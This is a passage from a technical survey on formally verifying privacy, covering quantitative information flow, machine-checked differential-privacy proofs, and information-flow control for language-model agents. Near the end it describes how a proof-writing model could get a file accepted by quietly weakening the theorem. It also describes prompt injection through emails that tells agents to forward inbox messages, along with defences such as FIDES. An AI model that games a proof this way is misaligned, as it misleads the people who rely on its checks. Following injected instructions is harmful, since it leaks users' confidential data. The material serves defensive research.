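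The oddity comes from using "knows" loosely. A published value of 42 is about 7.4 times as likely from a count of 40 as from a count of 38, which is evidence against 38 but far from proof. P_ε expresses a guarantee, whereas K_ε only marks where the guarantee at that ε no longer holds.

Kawamoto presents the formula as simpler than its equivalents in other logics. It is simpler because the DP inequality is in the definition of the links rather than in the formula, but the inequality still has to be proved for each procedure. The formula also covers only the case δ = 0.

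Kawamoto then applied the logic to learned models in *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2019) and *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2020). Both papers specify a classifier's accuracy, robustness to altered inputs, and fairness between groups, but neither covers membership inference or model extraction. The first paper explicitly leaves out how a classifier is obtained from its training data. In the second, each world is a test dataset, so the formulas cannot refer to a training record.

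One of the fairness formulas requires a classifier's predictions for two groups, such as men and women, to have nearly the same distribution. If the groups were members and non-members of the training set, the same formula would limit the advantage of an attacker who sees only the predicted labels. Both papers leave methods for checking their formulas to future work.

### Why privacy is a claim about pairs of runs

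Suppose two programs take a hospital's database as input. One always prints 42, and the other prints the number of patients with a certain condition. Only the second program leaks, but both print 42 when the database has 42 such patients, so that run alone can't distinguish them. Running both on a database with 41 such patients can, because the first still prints 42 and the second prints 41.

Many software requirements concern single runs. For example, one bad run disproves "The program never prints a patient's name". In 2008 Clarkson and Schneider coined the word *hyperproperty* for a requirement that relates several runs (Finkbeiner, 2025, *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*). DP is a hyperproperty because it compares runs on neighbouring datasets. Noninterference, the property that secret inputs have no effect on what an unauthorised observer sees, is also a hyperproperty.

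Ordinary temporal logics, which describe how a system behaves over time, cannot express such requirements because their formulas concern one run at a time. A logic called HyperLTL adds variables that stand for runs. In HyperLTL, a close relative of noninterference reads

∀π. ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G (o_π ↔ o_π′)

HyperLTL, a logic for hyperproperties, can require that for any two runs π and π′, if the public inputs l agree, then the outputs o agree at every step. Knowledge is also defined by comparing runs, since an observer knows φ if φ holds in every run that looks the same to the observer as the actual one. According to Finkbeiner, HyperLTL and the temporal logic of knowledge can each express properties that the other cannot, although a stronger hyperproperty logic includes both.

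If the training data are the secret, no useful model can meet the requirement above, because its parameters must depend on them. The requirement also leaves out probability. *HyperPCTL* (Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour, 2018) gives an example in which two processes race to set a public variable. One writes 1. The other counts down from a secret number h and then writes 2, and whichever writes last determines the final value. If a scheduler chooses at random which process moves next, the final value is 1 with probability 1/4 when h = 0, but 1/4,096 when h = 5. Both final values are possible in both cases, so an observer can learn about h only from their probabilities.

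Their logic, HyperPCTL, compares probabilities across runs of a *Markov chain*, a system that moves between a finite number of states with fixed probabilities. In slightly simplified notation, its formula for DP is

∀σ. ∀σ′. dbSim(σ, σ′) ⇒ Pr(output in S, from σ) ≤ e^ε · Pr(output in S, from σ′)

where σ and σ′ are starting states and dbSim means that their databases are neighbours. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour apply it to randomised response, a survey method for embarrassing questions. Each participant flips a coin and answers truthfully on tails. On heads, the participant flips again and says "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. People whose true answer is yes therefore say "yes" with probability 3/4, and people whose true answer is no say it with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so the survey satisfies DP with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

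Their model-checking algorithm checks such a formula by building a larger chain in which each state is a pair of states from the original, one for each run. A chain with a thousand states becomes one with a million. That is manageable for a survey but not for training a neural network, because even a tiny network with a thousand 32-bit parameters has around 10^9,633 possible settings before pairing. *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL* (2022) uses a related logic and samples runs instead of examining every state. Sampling can handle larger systems, but it gives statistical confidence rather than a proof.

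### A model as a channel

A system either satisfies a logical formula or does not, whereas *quantitative information flow* (QIF) measures the size of a leak. QIF treats the system as a *channel*, a table giving the probability of each output for each value of the secret. For example, a model might give a high-confidence answer with probability 0.8 for training members and 0.6 for non-members, with an attacker seeing only whether the confidence is high or low.

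| Secret | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Member | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Non-member | 0.6 | 0.4 |

*Bayes vulnerability* is the probability that an attacker who makes the best possible guess gets the secret right in one try. If half the candidates are members, it is 0.5 before the attacker sees an answer. High-confidence answers then go to 40 per cent of all candidates who are members and 30 per cent who are non-members, so the best guess after a high-confidence answer is "member". The remaining candidates get low-confidence answers. They are 10 per cent members and 20 per cent non-members, again as shares of all candidates, so the best guess for them is "non-member". The attacker is right with probability 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, an advantage of 0.2.

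The figure of 0.6 is an average over the two answers. The attacker is 57 per cent sure of membership after a high-confidence answer and 67 per cent sure of non-membership after a low-confidence one. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) warns that figures for single outputs can mislead when used to compare systems. In its example, engineers add a second sanitising step to a data release, and the attacker's chance of a correct guess appears to fall from 2/3 to 5/9. The new system looks safer in every case on the traditional measure, but the paper calls this conclusion erroneous.

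Bayes vulnerability also depends on how common members are. If only 10 per cent of candidates are members, the best guess is "non-member" whatever the model answers, and it is right 90 per cent of the time with or without the model. The measured leakage is therefore zero, but an attacker may still profit. Suppose an insurer gains €800 from each member it identifies and €100 from each non-member it correctly accepts. Without the model, its best policy is to accept everyone, which is worth €90 per applicant. With the model, it can treat everyone who gets a high-confidence answer as a member and accept the rest. It then correctly identifies members who make up 8 per cent of applicants and correctly accepts non-members who make up 36 per cent. This policy is worth 0.08 × 800 + 0.36 × 100 = €100 per applicant.

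*g-vulnerability* covers such cases. The analyst chooses a gain function g(w, x), which is the value to the attacker of guessing w when the secret is x. The attacker's best expected gain after seeing the output is

V_g = Σ_y max_w Σ_x π(x) · C(x, y) · g(w, x)

where π(x) is the prior probability of secret x and C(x, y) is the probability of output y given x. A gain of 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one gives Bayes vulnerability. Romanelli, Palamidessi and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning*, describe other gain functions for attackers who have several tries, or who only need to come close, as when guessing someone's location.

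An analyst who does not know the attacker's prior can assume the worst one. *Bayes Security* (2020) defines a measure equal to 1 minus the largest advantage under any prior. The largest advantage always occurs when the attacker must choose between two equally likely secrets, so the measure is 0.8 in the confidence example. The measure is a compromise between average-case and worst-case measures, because it concerns the two secrets that are easiest to tell apart but averages over outputs.

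### Mutual information and the exposed outlier

*Modelling and Quantifying Membership Information Leakage in Machine Learning* (Farokhi and Kaafar, 2020) uses *mutual information*, the standard measure in communication theory, which is the average amount by which an output reduces uncertainty about a secret. If a person has a 50% chance of being in the training set, revealing with certainty whether they are in it leaks 1 bit. The model in the confidence example leaks about 0.035 bits.

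Farokhi and Kaafar's measure averages over people as well as outputs, so it can hide an exposed individual. Suppose a model reveals nothing about 999 people but reveals one person's membership with certainty. Its average leakage is 0.001 bits, so it scores 35 times better than a model that leaks 0.035 bits about everyone. Farokhi and Kaafar acknowledge that their experiments always contain outliers, and leave a worst-case measure to future work. An average advantage has the same weakness, whereas DP's guarantee covers every individual.

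They also connect information to attacks through a second quantity, ρ. For each record, they compare the distribution of models trained with the record to the distribution of those trained without it, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. They add the divergences in both directions and average over records to get ρ. Their proof shows that the attacker's advantage is at most ½√ρ. The theorem as printed applies this limit to the attacker's probability of success, which cannot be right, because the limit would be zero for a model that leaks nothing, and a coin flip succeeds half the time. In the confidence example, ρ is 0.196 and the limit is 0.22, just above the true advantage of 0.20.

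Farokhi and Kaafar also prove that leakage tends to zero as the training set grows, assuming that there is a single best setting of the parameters. They apply this result to neural networks, which generally lack a single best setting because swapping two hidden units changes the parameters without changing any output. In experiments on US census records with linear regression, leakage and attack success both fell with more training data and with more noise. For a small neural network, they report only that attack success fell as the training set grew, and they did not calculate the leakage.

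### How far the methods reach real models

QIF has produced a practical result for private training. Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference*, treat a whole run of DP-SGD as a channel. The secret is which of several candidate records was in the training set, and the output is the full sequence of parameters during training. Their proof proceeds as follows:

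1. The largest advantage occurs with two equally likely secrets, so they consider only the two records that are easiest to tell apart.
2. They give the attacker the target record's noisy gradients directly, without the other records' gradients. This can only help the attacker.
3. Each training step uses the target record only with some probability, so over T steps the gradients follow a mixture of 2^T normal distributions. They approximate the mixture by a single normal distribution, with an error that shrinks as the noise grows.
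4. They calculate how far apart the distributions for the two records are, which gives a short formula limiting the advantage.

The resulting limits on membership inference match those from the best earlier methods and take orders of magnitude less time to compute. A similar calculation shows that DP-SGD protects a hidden attribute considerably better than it protects membership, so an owner concerned only about attributes could add less noise. Both limits assume that the attacker sees the parameters throughout training. An attacker who sees only the finished model should do worse, but Cherubin and colleagues tried and failed to prove a tighter limit for that case.

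*Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning* (Biswas, Dras and colleagues, 2025) uses QIF to compare two kinds of noise for private training. Gaussian noise can change both the length and the direction of a gradient, while von Mises–Fisher noise changes only its direction. The usual guarantees for the two use ε in different senses, so the paper first converts both to a common form of DP. Even with equal guarantees, Gaussian noise gave more accurate models, while von Mises–Fisher noise gave better protection against an attack that reconstructs training data from gradients.

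They found that *Bayes capacity* predicted protection against reconstruction better than ε and δ did. Bayes capacity is the largest factor by which an output can multiply an attacker's expected gain, across all priors and all non-negative gains. For a channel table, it is the sum of each column's largest entry, or 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 in the confidence example. The insurer's gain rose from €90 to €100, a factor of 1.11.

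So far, researchers have used these languages more to define and compare guarantees than to check actual models. The results on DP-SGD come from pen-and-paper proofs about noise. *Symbolic Quantitative Information Flow for Probabilistic Programs* (2024) notes that some applications of QIF rely on a person to encode the system as a channel. It automates part of the analysis for probabilistic programs, but leaves an efficient calculation of Bayes vulnerability to future work. The obvious method goes through every possible output, which is impractical for a realistic model because it has too many.

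Romanelli and colleagues estimate the leakage without building the table, by training a second model on pairs of secrets and outputs and measuring how well it guesses the secret. This was much more accurate than counting frequencies when there were many possible outputs. But a low estimate, like a failed attack, does not show that the leakage is small.

The channel definition would also suit model extraction, with the parameters as the secret and the query answers as the output. Farokhi and Kaafar, Cherubin and colleagues, and Biswas and colleagues study leaks of training data instead.

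## Machine-checked proofs of differential privacy

Most guarantees of differential privacy rest on proofs that only a few people have checked by hand. OpenDP, an open-source library that began as a collaboration between Harvard and Microsoft, keeps a written proof for each of its components, and a review board checks the proofs. Careful readers still miss errors, and even a correct proof may assume random noise that no computer can generate. Both problems have caused leaks in real software.

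### Wrong proofs and faulty noise

The best-known wrong proofs concern the *sparse vector technique*. Suppose a hospital monitors the number of patients with each of many conditions and wants an alert when a number reaches some threshold. Publishing a noisy version of every count would use privacy budget each time. The sparse vector technique publishes only whether each noisy count reaches a noisy threshold, and uses budget only for the counts that do. *Modular Verification of Differential Privacy in Probabilistic Higher-Order Separation Logic*, by Haselwarter, Aguirre and colleagues, cites a 2017 survey by Min Lyu, Dong Su and Ninghui Li that covers several published versions with faulty privacy proofs.

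A small change can break the technique, such as adding noise to the threshold but comparing it with the exact counts. Suppose 10 patients in dataset D have diabetes and 11 have asthma. In the neighbouring dataset D′, a diabetes patient replaces an asthma patient, so the counts are 11 and 10. The altered program checks diabetes, then asthma. It outputs "below, above" on D whenever the noisy threshold is 11. The same output on D′ would require a threshold greater than 11 and no greater than 10, which is impossible. An observer who sees "below, above" can therefore rule out D′, so the program does not satisfy DP for any finite ε.

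Rounding in the noise can also leak information. The textbook Laplace distribution covers all real numbers, but computers usually store numbers in *floating-point* form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. On a machine that keeps three digits, a true count of 0 plus noise of 0.0123 gives 0.0123. If the true count is 1, getting the same output would require noise of −0.9877, which has too many digits to store. The nearest values the machine can store, −0.988 and −0.987, give 0.012 and 0.013, so anyone who sees 0.0123 knows that the true count was not 1.

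Real machines keep about 16 digits, but they have similar gaps. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Ilya Mironov demonstrated the problem in 2012 and how other researchers have since built further attacks on it. One remedy is to use whole-number noise and calculate with exact fractions. The *discrete Laplace* distribution gives each whole number z a probability proportional to e^(−ε|z − m|), where m is the true count.

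### Two runs side by side

Because DP compares runs on neighbouring datasets, a proof can work through both runs at once. This is harder when the program draws a random number, because the two runs draw from different distributions. The proof must then specify a *coupling*, which matches outcomes in one run with outcomes in the other. In an approximate coupling, the probabilities of matched outcomes may differ by a factor of up to e^ε, and the proof records ε as privacy loss.

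Formally, let μ and μ′ be the two distributions, and let R be the relation that should hold between matched outcomes. An (ε, δ)-coupling exists if

E_μ[f] ≤ e^ε · E_μ′[g] + δ

for all functions f and g with values between 0 and 1 such that f(a) ≤ g(b) whenever a and b are related by R. Here E_μ[f] is the average of f under μ. If R is equality, f and g can both be 1 on some set S of outputs and 0 elsewhere. The averages are then the probabilities of S, and the formula becomes the definition of DP.

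A proof for the hospital's noisy count goes as follows:

1. The two runs calculate the true counts m and m′. One record changes a count by at most 1, so |m − m′| ≤ 1.
2. Each run draws a whole number from the discrete Laplace distribution centred on its own count. The proof matches each outcome z in one run with the same z in the other.
3. The probabilities of z in the two runs differ by a factor of at most e^(ε|m − m′|), which is at most e^ε. The matching therefore costs ε.
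4. The proof can now treat the two runs as holding the same number. Any later step that uses only this number, such as rounding it, has the same result in both runs and costs nothing.
5. The matched outputs are equal and the total cost is ε, so the program satisfies DP at ε.

Two actual runs would usually print different numbers. The proof treats these numbers as equal only as a technique, and step 3 accounts for the difference between their distributions.

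A proof can also match z with z + k, which adds ε·|k + m − m′| to the privacy bound. If k = m′ − m, both runs add the same noise and the bound does not increase. A proof can therefore increase the bound to make two numbers equal, or leave them slightly apart with no increase.

### A proof of the sparse vector technique

The choice of matching is essential for the sparse vector technique. If the hospital checks 1,000 counts and only the last reaches the threshold, adding up the cost of every comparison gives a total far above the true one. Haselwarter and colleagues checked a proof that charges only once, even if an analyst picks each question after seeing the earlier answers. The program adds noise of scale 2/ε to the threshold and 4/ε to each count, and it stops at the first count that reaches the threshold. The proof starts with a budget of ε:

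1. It spends ε/2 to match each noisy threshold t in the first run with t + 1 in the second.
2. The true counts in the two runs differ by at most 1. If the first run's noisy count is below t, the proof uses the free matching, in which both runs add the same noise. The second run's noisy count is then at most 1 higher, so it is below t + 1. Both runs answer "below" at no cost.
3. If the first run's noisy count is t or more, the proof matches it with a noisy count one higher in the second run, which is then at least t + 1. Both runs answer "above". This matching costs up to 2 · ε/4 = ε/2, which is the rest of the budget, and the program stops.

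A theorem by Haselwarter and colleagues allows a proof to choose a matching based on the outcome of the random draw, provided the two cases cannot overlap. The total ε is then the larger of the two cases' values rather than their sum. In the broken program with exact counts, step 3 fails because the count has no noise to shift.

### SampCert

De Medeiros and colleagues built SampCert, a library of more than 12,000 lines of proof in Lean. It covers the mathematics of differential privacy and the programs that generate the noise.

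Its mathematics has to cope with the many versions of DP in use. One of them, *zero-concentrated DP* (zCDP), suits Gaussian noise. It uses the *Rényi divergence*, which measures how far apart two output distributions P and Q are:

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ_z P(z)^α · Q(z)^(1−α)

A larger α gives more weight to outputs that are much more likely under P than under Q. A procedure satisfies zCDP with parameter ρ if the divergence between its outputs on neighbouring datasets is at most αρ for every α above 1. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a count gives ρ = 1/(2σ²).

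SampCert defines an abstract guarantee with one parameter, γ, to avoid repeating every proof for each version of DP. A version qualifies if someone proves a short list of facts about it. The values of γ must add up when procedures run one after another, post-processing must not increase γ, and a program that ignores its data must satisfy the guarantee at γ = 0. A guarantee at one γ must imply the guarantee at any larger γ, and it must be convertible to ordinary (ε, δ)-DP. For zCDP, the conversion is ε = ρ + √(4ρ · ln(1/δ)), so ρ = 0.1 gives ε of about 2.2 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

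SampCert includes proofs of these facts for ε-DP and zCDP, and the zCDP part takes about 3,000 lines. A proof about a new program can then use the abstract guarantee and apply to both definitions. For example, a hospital might publish how many patients fall into each of ten age bands. One record changes each count by at most 1, so the program adds enough noise to each count to limit its privacy loss to γ/10, for a total of γ. The checked proof for such a histogram takes fewer than 50 lines. This bound is looser than necessary, because adding or removing a patient affects only one band, and an extension of the library improves it. The sparse vector technique did not fit the abstract approach, so de Medeiros and colleagues proved a version of it directly for ε-DP, with the questions fixed in advance.

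The noise programs start from random bytes. One way to draw discrete Laplace noise is to toss a biased coin that succeeds with probability e^(−ε) and count the successes before the first failure. A fair coin toss then sets the sign. Zero would otherwise be counted twice, as +0 and −0, so the program discards −0 and starts again. All the arithmetic uses whole numbers and fractions.

Such a program contains a loop with no fixed limit, so its exact distribution is awkward to prove. De Medeiros and colleagues consider the loop with a limit on the number of rounds. With a fair coin, for example, the first failure comes on the third toss with probability 1/8. If the limit is too low to reach the third toss, that outcome has probability zero. Once the limit is high enough, the probability is 1/8 and stays the same at any higher limit. Proving the corresponding two facts for every outcome establishes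 the distribution of the unlimited loop.

The Gaussian program draws discrete Laplace numbers and rejects some of them so that the rest follow a discrete Gaussian distribution. The proof that this noise satisfies zCDP needs a result from Fourier analysis, which Lean's mathematical library already contained. The software has two methods of drawing Laplace noise, whose speeds vary with the noise level. Because both provably give the same distribution, it can switch between them without affecting privacy. In tests, the resulting Gaussian program ran more than twice as fast as a standard Python implementation of the same algorithm.

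The proofs do not cover some parts of the system. Lean can compile the programs using 57 lines of unverified C++. Amazon Web Services instead translates the programs into another language, Dafny, and from there into Python, so its version depends on those translations. Both routes assume that the source of random bytes is sound. The proofs also do not cover running time, although a loop that runs longer may reveal something about the noise it produced. De Medeiros and colleagues leave timing leaks to future work.

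Amazon had deployed only the noise programs when the paper appeared. The verified histogram and other queries were harder to fit into its existing database software. A checked noise program draws from the right distribution for the scale it is given, but if unverified code computes the wrong sensitivity, the scale will be wrong and the published result can still leak private information.

### Programs that manage a budget

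DP software often keeps a running record of the privacy budget. A *privacy filter* is a function that takes an analysis and the amount of budget it would use, checks whether enough remains, and either rejects the analysis or subtracts that amount and runs it. Privacy filters are hard to verify because they change their own stored data and must work for analyses that nobody has written yet.

Haselwarter and colleagues handle both difficulties with Clutch-DP, a *separation logic* whose rules they proved correct in Rocq. Separation logic lets one part of a proof own a location in the program's memory, which no other part can then change unnoticed. Clutch-DP treats the privacy budget the same way. A proof holds *privacy credits*, which it can split, store or pass to another part, but cannot use twice.

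The proof for the filter relies on the remaining budget stored by the program always being equal to the number of credits left in the proof. When the filter subtracts an amount from the budget, the same number of credits passes to the analysis. Anyone who proves that an analysis uses the amount it is supposed to can then use the filter without further privacy accounting.

Suppose a hospital has a privacy budget of 1 and wants to count patients with each of ten conditions. A rough count uses 0.05, and a more precise one, which the program runs only if the rough count is high, uses 0.2. A proof that fixed these amounts in advance would have to allow for all twenty counts, which use 2.5. With the filter, if only two conditions need precise counts, everything runs and uses a total of 0.9. If more do, the filter blocks any count that would take the total above 1.

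Clutch-DP can also verify a cache, which stores noisy answers and reuses them when someone repeats a question. Only new questions add to the privacy loss. If staff make 100 requests but ask only 12 different questions, each adding 0.05, the total is 0.6 rather than 5. A proof has to show that the privacy loss from a question depends on everything asked before, which is difficult in proof systems that don't support reasoning about stored data.

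Clutch-DP applies to programs in a small research language, so it does not verify the Python libraries that inspired its examples. It assumes a correct source of discrete Laplace noise, which SampCert could in principle supply. It has no rules for Gaussian noise or for the extra privacy from training on random batches. If a program's failure to finish could reveal something, the user must prove separately that it finishes.

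While preparing their examples, Haselwarter and colleagues found that the rule for Laplace noise in EasyCrypt, an older tool for relational proofs, was wrong. A user had accidentally relied on it in a proof about Report Noisy Max, an algorithm that publishes only which of several noisy counts is largest. EasyCrypt's rules for DP are part of the software that users have to trust, so nothing had checked the rule, whereas in Clutch-DP, Rocq would have rejected it.

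### How close this comes to DP-SGD

Most written proofs about DP-SGD treat its Gaussian noise as continuous, but SampCert and Clutch-DP cover only discrete noise. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (Sato, 2026) covers the continuous case in a library of 18,043 lines, which builds on an earlier Isabelle library for ordinary DP by Sato and Yasuhiko Minamide.

*Rényi DP* bounds the Rényi divergence for a chosen α by ρ. The divergence between two Gaussian distributions with means x and y and the same variance σ² is exactly α(x − y)²/(2σ²). The bounds for successive steps add up, and the total can then be converted to ordinary DP. The simplest conversion that Sato checked is ε = ρ + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), and the library also includes tighter ones.

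Sato then applied this to a training algorithm. In each round, the program includes every record with probability q. For each chosen record it clips the gradient to length C, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and updates the model. Replacing one record can change a clipped gradient by up to 2C, so the divergence at that update is at most 2αC²/σ². The record takes part in a round only with probability q, and over T rounds the checked limit is

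ρ = T/(α − 1) · ln(1 − q + q · e^((α−1)·2αC²/σ²))

Sato describes this as a rough limit. With 1,000 rounds, q = 1 per cent, σ = C and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives an ε of about 75 at best, which guarantees almost no privacy. Standard accounting for DP-SGD gives single-digit values at comparable settings. The results differ mainly because Sato's limit shrinks roughly in proportion to q, while the standard one shrinks in proportion to q².

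The algorithm also differs from DP-SGD, which adds up the clipped gradients in a batch and applies noise once to the total. This difference affects another of Sato's findings, a gap in a 2016 lemma by Martín Abadi and colleagues that underlies much of the accounting for DP-SGD. The counterexamples use tiny datasets from which the program may choose no records. Sato's version then adds no noise and outputs exactly zero, so a nonzero output can reveal that someone's record was in the dataset. DP-SGD adds noise even if the batch is empty, so these examples do not show a flaw in its usual analysis. Sato notes that the original proof compares distributions with the same amount of noise whether or not the record was chosen, which is correct when noise is added once per batch.

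| | SampCert | Clutch-DP | Sato's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant | Lean | Rocq | Isabelle |
| Noise | Discrete Laplace and Gaussian | Discrete Laplace | Continuous Gaussian |
| Proves that the noise program is correct | Yes | No | No |
| Covers programs that change stored data | No | Yes | No |
| Covers training on random batches | No | No | Yes, with a loose limit |

None of the three proves a guarantee for DP-SGD as companies run it. Such a proof would need a tight bound on privacy loss when batches are random and noise is added once per batch. It would also have to cover the program that selects the batches, clips the gradients and draws the noise, usually in floating-point arithmetic across many chips. The guarantee for VaultGemma, for example, still depends on pen-and-paper proofs and on software that implements them correctly.

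### Automatic checkers

Writing proofs in a proof assistant takes a lot of human work, so researchers have also built tools that check DP automatically. Many are programming languages with special type systems, which track how much one record can affect each value and reject programs that might exceed the privacy budget. Most cannot handle stored data that changes, or algorithms like the sparse vector technique, whose total privacy loss is lower than the sum of the losses from each step.

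No tool can correctly decide for every program whether it is differentially private. A program could run an arbitrary calculation and publish the data if the calculation ends. Deciding whether this program is private requires deciding whether the calculation ends, which no general method can do. Bhusal, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Algorithms for Verifying Differential Privacy with Gaussian Distributions*, note that the problem is undecidable even for programs whose only randomness is fair coin tosses.

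They therefore consider a narrower class of programs, those without loops and with a finite number of possible inputs and outputs. Loops with a fixed number of rounds are allowed, because a programmer can write out each round. These programs may use Gaussian noise, which earlier automatic tools could not analyse effectively. The probability that a Gaussian variable falls in a given range has no simple exact formula, so their tool, DiPApprox, calculates upper and lower limits for the probability of each output. It integrates over a finite range and adds a limit on the probability outside it. For example, the chance that a Gaussian variable falls more than six standard deviations from its mean is below 1 in 30 million.

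For each pair of neighbouring inputs u and u′, the tool then estimates

δ* = Σ_o max(Pr[o | u] − e^ε · Pr[o | u′], 0)

where the sum runs over all outputs o. This is the smallest δ for which the DP inequality holds for that pair in that direction. The formula saves a great deal of work, because checking every set of outputs separately would mean about a million sets for a program with only 20 outputs.

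Suppose a program prints "high" with probability 0.8 on one dataset and 0.6 on its neighbour, and otherwise prints "low". At ε = 0.1, δ* is 0.137 in one direction and 0.179 in the other. The tool can prove that the program satisfies DP at δ = 0.2 and that it does not at δ = 0.1. If its bounds are too loose to decide, it returns "unknown", and the user can ask for greater precision. Enough precision always settles the question unless δ exactly equals one of these critical values, which is why Bhusal and colleagues call the problem "almost decidable".

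DiPApprox verified Gaussian versions of the sparse vector technique and Report Noisy Max, and it found violations in insecure variants. Each result applies to a particular ε and a finite set of inputs, such as lists of a fixed length with answers from a small range, whereas a proof in Clutch-DP can cover lists of every length. DP-SGD is also outside the class, because its output is a vector of continuous parameters.

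### Correct proofs of the wrong theorem

A proof assistant will accept a valid proof about a bad definition, as an example from Sato's work shows. Isabelle, like many proof assistants, defines any number divided by zero as zero, and it also defines the logarithm of zero as zero. These conventions are usually harmless, but the Rényi divergence divides by the probability of an output on the neighbouring dataset, which can be zero.

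Under Isabelle's conventions, a program that publishes its dataset would count as perfectly private. Each of its outputs has probability 1 on one dataset and 0 on the neighbour, and the conventions make every term in the divergence zero, as well as the logarithm of their sum. Sato defines the zero cases separately, so the divergence is infinite, as it should be.

SampCert protects against such mistakes by requiring every version of DP to convert to (ε, δ)-DP. Nobody could prove the conversion for the faulty divergence, because the program that publishes everything would be a counterexample. The protection works only if the definition of (ε, δ)-DP is correct.

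The risk is greater when a language model writes the formalisation. Models can now write long proofs for proof assistants, which could save much of the labour behind libraries of this size. But a model whose task is to get a file accepted can succeed by changing what the file proves. It might define neighbouring datasets so that no two datasets qualify, which would make every program count as private. It might prove the guarantee for one fixed dataset, add noise at a point where the real program does not, or assume the hardest step as an axiom. The proof assistant would report no errors, and the theorem could still be named "DP-SGD is private".

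It is safer for a person to write the definitions and the theorem first, and let the model write only the proof. The person can then confirm that the statement has not changed and have the proof assistant list every axiom the proof uses. Simple tests also help catch bad definitions. A program that ignores its data should satisfy the definition at ε = 0, one that publishes its data should fail at every ε, and a count with Laplace noise of scale 1 should pass at ε = 1 but fail at ε = 0.9.

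## Proofs about information flow in language-model agents

Even a complete proof for DP-SGD would cover only the records used in training. Companies also give trained models access to email, files and calendars so they can work as *agents*. In an agent, a program lets the model call tools such as "read inbox" or "send message" and returns the results to it. If an agent reads a confidential file and copies a line of it into a message to an outsider, no value of ε limits the leak, because it does not come from the training data.

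An attacker can cause such a leak through *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in text the agent will read, such as an email telling it to forward the top message in the inbox. An agent can also leak data without injection, by misjudging who may know what. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, got agents to reveal private records through what looked like ordinary requests to collaborate. They argue that a model cannot reliably guard the data, because the attacker writes part of the text the model bases its decision on. *Information-flow control* gives the decision to a separate program, which labels data and checks the labels before each tool call.

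### Labels

The simplest labels are "secret" and "public". Anything derived from secret data is secret, and secret data may not reach a public destination. A more detailed label lists the people who may read a piece of data. Text derived from two sources may go only to people who may read both, so its label is the intersection of the two lists. Data can also have an integrity label, "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything derived from both kinds is untrusted.

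Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email:

1. The agent reads an email from Priya with a preview of the quarterly sales. Its label is {Alex, Priya}.
2. It reads an email from Marco, who would like to know the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. The label is {Alex, Marco}.
3. The model drafts a reply to Marco. Both emails were in front of it, so the draft gets the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.
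4. The agent tries to send the draft. Marco is not on its label, so the checking program stops the call or asks Alex.

If Priya had copied Marco in, the draft's label would have been {Alex, Marco} and the agent could have sent it. The check does not depend on the draft's wording, so rephrasing the draft cannot get around it. For the same reason, the check would also block a reply that said only "I'll get back to you next week".

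### FIDES and the limits of tracking copies

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) builds these checks into a system called FIDES. The paper starts from a simple *planner*, the part of the program that queries the model and passes on its tool calls. The planner keeps one label for the whole conversation, and that label is initially trusted and public. The planner combines it with the label of each tool result, and every call the model then proposes inherits the combined label. One policy allows consequential actions only if the label is still trusted, and another allows a message only if all its recipients may read its contents.

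With this planner, a single outside email makes the whole conversation untrusted. FIDES avoids that by storing such a result in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. Suppose Alex wants to send a colleague a summary of three emails. The model requests the emails and receives a variable name. It then calls a second, *quarantined* model, which has no tools, to summarise the variable's contents. The summary is also stored in a variable, and the first model passes that variable's name to the "send" tool. An instruction hidden in the emails can spoil the summary but can't redirect the agent. The summary keeps the emails' list of readers, so the confidentiality check still applies.

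The guarantee for this kind of tracking is *explicit secrecy*. Let g be the combined effect on the stored data of any sequence of steps the agent might carry out. If two stores d₁ and d₂ agree on everything public, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) must too. The definition applies the same steps to both stores, so it rules out copying secret data into a public place but does not cover how the agent chose the steps.

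Suppose the agent reads the sales figures and then sends Marco a public press release about growth if sales beat the target, or another public one about savings if they did not. The agent has copied nothing secret, but Marco can work out whether sales beat the target. Explicit secrecy permits this, whereas noninterference would not, because the secret affects what Marco sees. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive because, in their setting, it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had called a tool that might read a secret.

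They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated workspace, travel, banking and Slack environments, into which attackers inject instructions. An ordinary agent without checks fell for 152 attacks and FIDES with its checks for none, by the researchers' own count after they removed cases the benchmark had misjudged. The checks reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack:

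| Tasks completed (GPT-4o) | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

FIDES did worse on the travel tasks because GPT-4o had trouble working with variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of them.

No attacks succeeded, but Costa and colleagues had set up the test by marking as untrusted every type of field that any attack in the benchmark used. The experiment therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but gives no evidence about how often labels would be right in practice.

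### A language with a noninterference theorem

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves noninterference for agents in general. The paper defines a small programming language, the LLMbda calculus, in which calling a model is an ordinary operation, like applying a function. A program can send a prompt, receive a reply, make a temporary copy of the conversation, or clear it. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation. A reply gets the label of the conversation that produced it, and if the reply is code, the code runs under that label too.

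When a program branches on a secret, everything it does inside the branch is also labelled secret, so a check on the "send" tool would stop both press releases.

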